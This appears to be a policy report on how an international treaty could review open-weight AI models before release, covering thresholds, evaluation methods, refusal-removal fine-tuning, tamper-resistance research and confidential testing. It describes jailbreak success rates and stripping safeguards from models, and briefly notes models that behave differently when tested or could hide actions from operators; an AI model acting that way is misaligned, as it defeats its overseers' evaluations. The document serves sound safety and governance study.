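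Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example above, the threshold would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 100,000 times what the hacking fine-tune used. The rule saves small businesses a lot of paperwork, but reviewers would hardly ever see a dangerous derivative because of it.

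Experts who want to change the threshold disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, because training compute keeps growing and a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the leading developers. A release review, however, aims to catch dangerous models, so its threshold should fall as algorithms improve.

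### Bills in Congress

Three bills would replace the voluntary American framework with binding rules. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a national version of release review. Developers of advanced models would need approval before release, and independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published their plan on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary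 could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which would cover developers above certain levels of compute, revenue and spending. The regulator could raise those levels but would have no stated power to lower them, so dangerous models could gradually fall outside its authority as algorithms improve. The regulator would also have 180 days to define a "substantial" modification of a model, so the bill itself doesn't settle the hardest question about derivatives.

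Revenue is an especially poor criterion for deciding which open-weight models must be reviewed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. This protects start-ups from heavy costs. But a small laboratory that gives its model away may earn very little, even though its weights are as easy to download as anyone else's.

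An earlier Senate bill dealt with open release more directly. It would require developers above a high compute threshold to join a federal testing programme and ban them from deploying a model until they complied. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill counts open-source release as deployment. A treaty would need the same definition to make clear that its rules cover publication.

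### When treaty members define a covered model differently

An American company could train an open-weight model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that turns out to be excellent at hacking. The US framework would exempt the model because its weights will be open. It would fall below the EU's threshold, so the developer would have to assess systemic risks only if the Commission designated it. China's filing rules would apply only if someone offered it as a public service there. If a treaty required each member to submit the models it already covers, this one might never be submitted, even if the US, the EU and China all joined.

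As with national licensing decisions, the most lenient member would set the limit for everyone. Developers would also have a reason to move the final stage of training, or the company that publishes the weights, to whichever member required the least.

A treaty would therefore need its own minimum definition, which members could widen but not narrow. It would have to cover publication explicitly, apply to both open and closed models, and combine a compute threshold with a capability screen. Members might also want the right to require review of a model that its home state had not submitted, if they could show some evidence of danger. This would help with distilled models and with derivatives from known companies. The right would need a limit, since a government could otherwise use it to delay a rival's releases.

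The United States would have particular trouble with a shared test for deciding which models to submit. Its current test for a covered model is classified, and Axios reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government could be among the trusted partners who get early access. China could not check whether American officials had applied a secret test honestly, and it would be unlikely to take their word that an American model had scored below the threshold. The members would have to write a separate test that all of them could see, and accept that developers would see it too.

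## How a submitted model would be tested

A treaty body's testers would have to find out both what an open-weight model can do as submitted and what others could turn it into, because approving the model in effect approves whatever people can cheaply make from it. No international body does this testing yet. OpenAI did most of it on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing the model in August 2025, and the American and British institutes do parts of it on Chinese models.

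### Why refusals count for little

Developers of open models have often reported how reliably their models refuse dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, argues that this describes only the version the developer releases. On one test, made up of open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After OpenAI removed its refusals and trained it further on biology, the model scored higher than the experts.

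A reviewer who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew nothing useful to an attacker. Outsiders routinely make copies like the second version. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of gpt-oss copies without refusals have appeared since its release, and that Hugging Face holds thousands of such copies of advanced open models. Testers should therefore give an open model credit only for protections that still work when other people can modify it.

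### Choosing the threats

Testers first need to decide who might misuse the model and how. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This choice determines how hard the testers have to try. If they assumed an amateur with one graphics card, they could stop much sooner, but their result would be weak evidence of what a criminal group or a government could do.

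The tests also depend on the kind of harm. In biology, OpenAI's "High" risk level means a model gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. Testers therefore check whether the model can explain laboratory work and find mistakes in that work. In hacking, OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to do more of their work, so a model's ability to carry out a long attack by itself matters more than its answers to questions.

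Loss of control is harder to test and has received less attention. Wallace and colleagues did not test self-improvement, the closest category in OpenAI's rules, because gpt-oss was far from the danger level and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that. Omitting the test was reasonable for one model in 2025, but a treaty body could not omit it for every later model. It would probably need to test whether a model can hide its actions from its operators, copy itself to other machines or help build a stronger successor.

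### Measuring the model as submitted

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes three difficulties when one country tests another's model. The testers must have the right model, the process must be secure for both sides, and the tests must measure what they are supposed to measure. According to the paper, the third problem could remain after engineers solve the other two.

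Even with the right files, a mistake in the settings can make a model look weaker than it is. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights, ran them on their own servers and repeated two of the developer's published tests to check the set-up. They also used Z.ai's recommended wording for mathematics questions. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower.

The choice of tests can matter even more. In DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 Pro model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that were not public. In one of these two, models had to rewrite software in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%, but they were only five points apart on a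 well-known public test of software repairs.

To combine tests of different difficulty, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts ability into a points scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

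An overall score is useful for ranking models, but a treaty body should not base a release decision on it. A model could be poor at mathematics and still be good enough at hacking to do serious damage. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models report separate results for several fields.

| Model | Published | Capability | Refusals and other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than V3.1 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests; US models answered 8% |
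| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Tested for political censorship only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind US models | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in hacking | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well below leading US models | Did not stop exploit writing or simulated attacks |

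A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Kimi K3 is the only model in the table whose results were published before its weights were released. Users and officials got the results for the other models after the weights were already available.

### Testing a model without its protections

The OpenAI team next tested gpt-oss after making changes an attacker might make. They first trained it to almost never refuse while keeping its general abilities. They then trained one copy of that version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises from competitions. Few attackers could match the training system they used, which was the same one used for OpenAI's own reasoning models.

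The biology version improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still found fewer mistakes in laboratory instructions than human experts. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its High level. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and found that the two models did about equally well on average.

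Training the model to hack achieved much less. Any improvement on professional-level competition problems was within the margin of error. Every model, including o3, failed on all five simulated networks unless the testers gave hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Most of its failures also came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

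That last result may not hold for newer models. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, with no special training by the testers. A model that can already manage long tasks might benefit more from hacking practice than gpt-oss did.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking even after this training. Petropoulos and colleagues call the approach sensible but object that OpenAI used its own rules and made the decision without outside oversight. SecureBio, an outside group, supplied some of the evidence, which partly addresses this criticism, but OpenAI still decided what the evidence meant.

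CAISI does not go as far with Chinese models. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, it switched off the outer filters on American closed models to measure their full abilities, but left every model's own refusals in place. CAISI acknowledges that people can remove these refusals from an open model and treats its misuse results as a lower bound. Leaving them in place probably made little difference to the hacking results, because GLM-5.2 never refused to write exploits. The limitation is more serious in biology, where CAISI recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

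Evidence about Kimi K2.5 has a similar limitation. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a risk evaluation in which K2.5 refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did, and gives this as an example of Chinese open models being riskier than American ones. The result is a good reason for concern about people using K2.5 as published, but the gpt-oss study shows that a refusal rate reveals little about an altered copy. To decide whether K2.5 was safe to release, a reviewer would need to know how much correct and useful help it could give once its refusals were removed.

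### Protections meant to survive further training

Testers should check any developer's claim that its protections are too hard to remove, because such defences have a poor record. *TamperBench* (2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, some with special defences. Defences added late in training, when developers teach a model how to behave, largely failed.

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and withstood all but one of the attacks better than the other defences did. Training on ordinary text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it weakened some of the other defences.

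This is the best result so far for a protection that stays with the weights, but the attack used far less training than a treaty might allow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the models have 6.9 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb, training one on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about nine hours. The MIRI draft would allow around 800 times as much further training without approval, and OpenAI's imagined attacker could easily pay for it.

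Later work also questions why the filtered models resisted attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model trained without a set of harmful data contains no information from that particular set, but the proof puts no limit on how quickly the model could learn the material afterwards. In an experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models, a simple adjustment to a filtered model's weights let it fit the attackers' training data essentially as well as an unfiltered model. Fitting training data is easier than answering new questions, so the filtering may still offer some protection. Even so, a certificate of careful filtering could not replace a test that tries to train the harmful ability back in.

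In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by suppressing a subject while the model learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Bringing a one-billion-weight model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The trade-off between this protection and the model's other knowledge improved in larger models, but Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2,800 times as many weights as the one-billion-weight model.

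Partial filtering of training data seems to do little to reduce a model's ability in biology. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several general biology datasets. The finished model performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut those datasets. Filtering also makes models less useful to legitimate users. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents also removes useful material.

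Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because some dangerous biology is specialised knowledge that most users never need. A programmer who can find and repair security flaws already knows much of what an attacker knows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate defensive knowledge from offensive knowledge. A filtered model can also regain missing knowledge by looking things up online, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, so testers should give it search tools before deciding that it lacks an ability.

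Researchers have even less evidence about specialised biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on some of the missing genomes and improved several abilities with harmful uses. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the experiment cannot show how much protection the filter gave.

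### Comparing the model with what is already public

If testers find that a submitted model can help a beginner with dangerous laboratory work, they next need to establish whether the beginner could get the same help elsewhere. A model's marginal risk is the additional danger from releasing it, given what people can already use.

OpenAI relied heavily on this comparison, testing gpt-oss against three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The specially trained version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest. In SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek's model by about three to five points, even when DeepSeek's model could search the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

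The researchers probably overstated the difference, because they gave extra training to their own model but not to the others. An international body could correct this by giving the leading public models the same training, but it would have to repeat the most expensive part of the test for each one. It could save work by keeping the trained versions for later comparisons.

A reviewer can also reach the wrong conclusion by relying on a single test. On one hacking test, CAISI scored Kimi K2 Thinking at 50.5% and gpt-oss at 42.2%. On another, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and gpt-oss scored 49.5%. A reviewer using only the first test would have thought Kimi K2 Thinking raised the danger posed by the best open models, but the second test alone would have shown no increase.

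A more basic objection to judging by marginal risk is that the baseline shifts with each release. Suppose a reviewer considers a score of 60 on a hacking test dangerous, but clears any model that beats the best public one by no more than three points. If the best public model scores 45, five successive releases could score 48, 51, 54, 57 and 60, and all would pass, including the last, which the reviewer considers dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Petropoulos and colleagues also call the comparison "a moving target". They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable evaluations.

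An absolute limit would stop the fifth model. But once a developer outside the treaty publishes a model that scores 60, refusing another with the same score protects hardly anyone and penalises the developer that agreed to be tested. Reviewers should probably apply the absolute limit unless an equally dangerous model is already public. The developer should have to show that the public model is as easy to run and modify as its own, since a dangerous ability is less available if it needs 64 specialised chips than if it runs on a laptop.

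Besides other models, a beginner can already use textbooks, search engines and human teachers. An uplift study measures the difference the model makes by giving it to one group, giving another group only ordinary tools, and comparing how well they do. Such studies come closer to answering the reviewer's question than multiple-choice tests do, but recruiting people and watching them work takes time. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, is still working on guidance and has asked for comments by February 2027 on a draft about uplift studies.

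### Writing a finding with its uncertainty

The testers then have to make these measurements useful to governments. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 shows why a score alone is not enough. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated company attack, which is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, and their true rates are also uncertain. K3 was well behind them in the average number of steps completed, which is a clearer sign of the difference between the models.

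A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can retry. If K3's true rate were 10%, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). Whether repeated attempts are practical depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their hacking version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level competition problems. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would be reluctant to do so against a live system whose owners might notice.

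Zero successes in a test also leave some doubt about what a model can do. K3 never gained full control in 41 exploit-writing tasks, but if those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%. All of them involved the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, so they are weaker evidence about other software. ExecutiveGov describes NIST guidance that separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on a wider population of similar ones. Test reports usually give accuracy on the fixed set, although governments care about the wider population.

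UK AISI / CAISI made some of this clear by labelling the assessment preliminary, giving K3's overall hacking score a wider margin because it came from only one set of tasks, and listing ways in which the simulated network was easier than a real one. A treaty body should also state how much effort went into the test. AISI gave models five attempts at each short hacking task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used more tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. This makes the ranking more convincing, but it does not show how far an attacker could get with special training.

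The finding should therefore report how often the model succeeded and under what conditions: which version the team tested, what tools and training it received, and how much the team spent. "No dangerous ability found" is stronger evidence after a week of trying to train one into the model than after an afternoon of asking it questions.

### How a finding goes out of date

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and even strong teams admit that theirs had gaps. Wallace and colleagues say their training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also say they used fairly simple tools, although earlier research had shown that dividing a hacking task among several cooperating copies of a model could improve results. They did not try training gpt-oss on the biological documents OpenAI had filtered out.

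Developers can keep improving a model after its release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that both use the same base model of 700 billion weights and that the company attributes all of the gains to further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the new version's weights for two weeks of safety work because of how well it could find and exploit security flaws.

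Most outsiders could not have repeated this, because they lack Z.ai's computing power and knowledge of the model. But someone with similar resources could have started from the published GLM-5.2. A reviewer who tested that model only as Z.ai submitted it would have missed abilities that a skilled team could add within a couple of months. The reviewer could leave a safety margin for such improvements, though nobody has good evidence of how large it should be.

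Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is concerned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. Extra training to bring out a model's abilities gives testers some protection against a model that performs below its ability, but it is less useful for finding behaviour that appears only in circumstances the testers don't think to try.

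### Whether two countries would get the same result

A treaty would work better if testers in different countries could reach the same finding independently. The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, have come close in at least one case. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, though not on AISI's longer simulated attack. CAISI used different tests and also found that the two models performed alike.

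The two institutes' headline figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro look further apart. AISI matched it to a closed model released five months earlier, while CAISI put it eight months behind. But AISI measured short hacking tasks and CAISI combined five fields, so they could both be right. Even the same test can give slightly different numbers. CAISI's July report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the exploit-writing tasks, while the joint report on Kimi K3 scored GLM-5.2 at 24%. If a treaty set its limit at 22%, the model would be under the limit in one report and over it in the other.

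Governments have begun to work on common methods. The American and British institutes have tested a model together before its release, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government testing bodies, has published a list of key practices and open questions. The Kimi K3 assessment is the most relevant joint exercise for open weights, but the two institutes published a single set of results, so it does not show whether they would have agreed if they had worked separately. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and repeatable "are only beginning to emerge".

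Agreement between Britain and the United States is also an easier test than agreement between the United States and China. The United States and China both already evaluate open models. Loke and Casper write in The Wire China that a think tank linked to the Chinese government has examined 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. But Chinese officials would have reason to distrust an American-led test. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, a measure that a treaty with China could hardly include.

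Both countries could start by testing the same published model separately and comparing their scores and methods. If American testers found that GLM-5.2 could write a working exploit and Chinese testers found that it could not, the two teams could exchange settings and repeat the task until they knew why their results differed. They could do this with several old models before either side had to accept the other's finding about a new one.

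## Who sees the weights and the test results

American and Chinese testers can compare results on a published model without revealing much to each other, because both can download it. A model awaiting release is still private, and so are the questions its testers plan to ask. Before testing starts, the developer, the treaty body and the governments involved have to agree on who will see the weights, the questions and the results.

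### What each side wants to hide

The developer's most obvious secret is the weights, which a competitor could copy. Its training data and code stay valuable for longer because they would also help a rival build the next model. Scher and colleagues recognise that training data may include health records and banking details. The MIRI draft therefore requires a log of who looked at which data when the technical body's staff examine it under supervision, and it bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away.

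Testers want to hide their questions so that developers cannot train a model to fail them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that developers could also train a model to behave safely only while answering them. Questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. Some questions also contain dangerous information. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives the example of information about biological weapons, which an evaluator may need to keep from a model's owner.

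Governments may not want a rival to learn how good their companies' models are at hacking, or which abilities their experts fear most. The United States already classifies its hacking benchmark. Testing can also create new secrets, because a model may find an unknown flaw in widely used software. Whoever hears about the flaw first can fix it or use it to break in.

### Why open release changes the problem

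Most research on confidential testing deals with closed models, whose developers want to keep the weights secret permanently, but the developer of a candidate model plans to publish them. If the treaty body clears the model, the weights need protection only for the weeks of the review, and the developer loses little more than its head start if they are stolen during that time. Trask and colleagues note that evaluators can run private questions on their own machines after release.

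A theft matters much more if the model turns out to be dangerous, because the thief could publish weights that the treaty body was about to refuse. That would do the same harm as a false clearance. Security during the review therefore protects the public more than the developer. A refused model stays dangerous after the review ends, so someone has to guard its weights for as long as the refusal stands.

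A developer can keep its training data and methods secret even after an open release, and testers can do most of their work without them. Testers would need the data mainly to check a claim that the developer had filtered out dangerous material. A treaty could require developers to submit the weights and the files needed to run the model, and to submit training data only when they rely on such a claim.

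### Where the tests could run

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to send the model to the treaty body. Article XIII of the MIRI draft takes this approach, and the technical body's officials would run tests at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. They could keep their test questions private and retrain the model to bring out its abilities. But the body would hold unreleased models from many developers, which would make it a tempting target. *Secure AI infrastructure*, a UK government call for information, describes protecting weights strongly without losing performance as a new technical challenge. Three British government bodies, including AISI, have started a joint research programme on it.

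Inspectors could instead go to the developer and watch its staff run the tests, so the weights would stay where they are. The IAEA can examine especially sensitive nuclear plant designs in a similar way, on the state's premises and without taking a copy. But the developer's staff would see the test questions, and inspectors could find it hard to confirm which code was running. The developer would also do any extra training meant to reveal dangerous abilities, and it has a reason not to try hard.

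Outside testers of closed models often have even less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that in most current evaluations, testers can only send the model questions and read its answers. That access would be far too limited for testing a model whose users will be able to change the weights.

A compromise would be a data centre that both sides help to guard and have checked for hidden equipment. Testers would have full access to the model inside, but could take out only approved results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using inspectors in such a data centre when tests require fine-tuning the model or examining its inner workings. No such facility is available yet. Baker and colleagues' list of infrastructure that governments still need to build includes small clusters that both sides can secure.

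### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. Using one would reduce the need to trust the people running the computer.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it. When the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software it has loaded, and the chip signs the list of hashes with its key. The developer and the tester each check that the hashes in this signed list, called an attestation, match the software they agreed to use. If they do, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down, and neither side sees the other's files.

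Both sides must also approve the code, since a malicious program could copy secrets out of the enclave. This is a problem if the code is itself a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Early trials used public material in place of secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five biology questions. The trial took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing the test and agreeing on what to run.

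*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran longer tests on a small Llama model, but in an enclave without a graphics chip. The model produced about two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside an enclave. Nvidia's H100 chip can now run a model inside an enclave with less than 5% loss of speed.

In the 2026 trial that Trask and colleagues report, both sides had real secrets. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety questions that no model had processed before. AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal, because it could not inspect some of the company's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement, but a Chinese inspector testing an American model probably would not accept it.

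*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates the feasibility of this method as medium and estimates that it needs one to four years of development. They say the technology is "not production-ready yet" but is very close, and that the problem is solved in principle. They are mainly unsure whether existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a determined government, because the chips have not had enough real-world testing. If the chips have flaws that engineers cannot repair, they think reliable tests could take several more years.

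When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the protection worked on only one H100 at a time, and Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would fill at least 18 of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the links between chips, so one enclave can cover several chips. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed in 2025, in which someone extracts secrets by fitting a small device between a machine's memory and its slot. Fixing the underlying weakness requires new processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so guarded data centres are safer, but under a treaty the attacker might be the government that supplies the guards.

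Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and these trials used enclaves from American companies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This would make the result more convincing, but each enclave would contain the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one could leak both.

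An enclave is also poorly suited to much of the work in a release review. It works for a fixed list of questions, but testers of an open-weight model need to retrain it, change its tools and try again, and both sides would have to approve each new program. A jointly guarded data centre is probably the better choice for open-weight models, especially because the weights of any model that passes will soon be public. Enclaves would be more useful for closed models.

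### Checking that the published weights are the tested ones

Developers often change a model between outside testing and release. With open weights, anyone can find out whether this has happened.

When a model arrives, the treaty body would calculate a hash for each file. Anyone with the same file can calculate the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, so the body can safely publish the hashes with its decision. After the release, users can check the files they download by calculating the hashes and comparing them with the published list. On a computer that processes 500 megabytes a second, hashing Kimi K3 would take about 47 minutes. Users would need to trust only the body's list, not the developer or the hosting site. The developer and its home state can check that list against their own copy of the model.

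A hash mismatch shows that the files differ, but not whether the difference is harmless. This is a problem for developers who publish several compressed versions of a model, because each has its own hash. They could submit every version, or use a method from Schnabl and colleagues in which an enclave compresses the original and signs a record linking its hash to that of the compressed version. The body should also hash the settings files that come with the weights, because they affect how the model behaves.

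Users of a closed model cannot make this comparison because they receive answers rather than files. They could repeat some of the tests through the developer's service and compare the results, but they might miss a small change. Schnabl and colleagues would run the public service in an enclave as well, and attach to each answer a signed record of which model produced it. That could work, but users would again have to trust the hardware.

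Hashes are much less useful for enforcing a refusal. A hosting site could block files whose hashes match those of a refused model, but anyone could get past the block by changing one weight.

### Keeping a refused model

After a refusal, both the developer and the treaty body may have copies of the weights. The body may also have versions that its testers trained to hack or to give advice on biological weapons. These are more dangerous than the model the developer submitted, and an attacker would probably prefer to steal them.

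The safest rule would be to destroy the altered versions and the body's own copy once the developer can no longer appeal. The body would keep the hashes and test records. If it later needed to repeat a test, the developer could resubmit the model, and the body could use the hashes to check whether it was the same one. This would resemble the IAEA's practice of leaving sensitive designs with the state, which must keep them available for another examination. But testers would have to redo the extra training that produced the altered versions.

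If the review body refused a model and destroyed its copies of the weights, the developer would still have its own. The developer might still want to use the model or sell access to it, so the weights could be on servers in active use. The home state would have to make sure the developer protected them, although nobody could rule out other copies. If the treaty lets a refused model operate as a closed service, it also needs security rules for that service.

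The MIRI draft leaves much of this unspecified. The technical body must maintain "robust security practices", but the details of monitoring would go in an annex that Scher and colleagues have not written.

### Conflicting rules in the MIRI draft

Articles X and XIII of the MIRI draft conflict over who may see a model and its test results. Under Article XIII, member states get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The technical body may tell them which tests it ran and give them a summary of the results. Under Article X, the body must give the United States and China all the information it "receives or generates", unfiltered.

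If a French company's model is tested, the technical body receives the weights and produces detailed results. Read literally, Article X gives both to the US and Chinese governments, while the French government may get only a summary. Those two governments would then have copies of the model even if it were too dangerous to publish.

A lawyer could reconcile the articles by treating the specific rule in Article XIII as an exception to the general one in Article X. That would probably protect the weights, but it is less clear that it would protect the results, because Article XIII permits the body to share a summary without forbidding it to share more. If the model had found a flaw in common software, American and Chinese intelligence agencies might learn of it before the software's maintainers could fix it.

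Scher and colleagues made Article X broad because they expect the United States and China to insist on checking compliance with their own analysts. But the same article requires the body to protect commercial and state secrets. In their notes, they discuss a related tension between this confidentiality and Article XIII, which lets the head of the technical body release details to members or the public if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. They reply that the IAEA has published detailed reports despite its duty of confidentiality. This is a reasonable defence of publication, but it does not explain why two members should see what the others cannot.

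A narrower Article X could still serve its purpose. The body could give both governments its test records and let their experts observe, but withhold the weights, training data and details of unfixed software flaws. Other members would have good reason to ask for the same records, since a cleared model would reach their citizens too.

### How other treaties protect secrets

Earlier arms control agreements faced the same problem of showing enough to prove compliance without giving away secrets.

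| Agreement | Who receives the information | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA standard agreement | The IAEA's board and staff who need it | No disclosure to other states, organisations or people |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The treaty's inspectors and secretariat | Minimum necessary information; releases only under approved procedures |
| START I (missile tests) | The other country | Covers flight data, not the missile itself |

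The IAEA's rule is nearly the opposite of Article X. Even its board may receive specific information only as far as the agency's work requires. The IAEA can publish a summary of the nuclear material it monitors if the board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. A treaty body should not require the states' agreement, because a home state could withhold it to suppress an embarrassing finding about one of its companies.

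The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules, partly because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs. A state can identify and protect equipment or documents that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection, provided it still demonstrates compliance.

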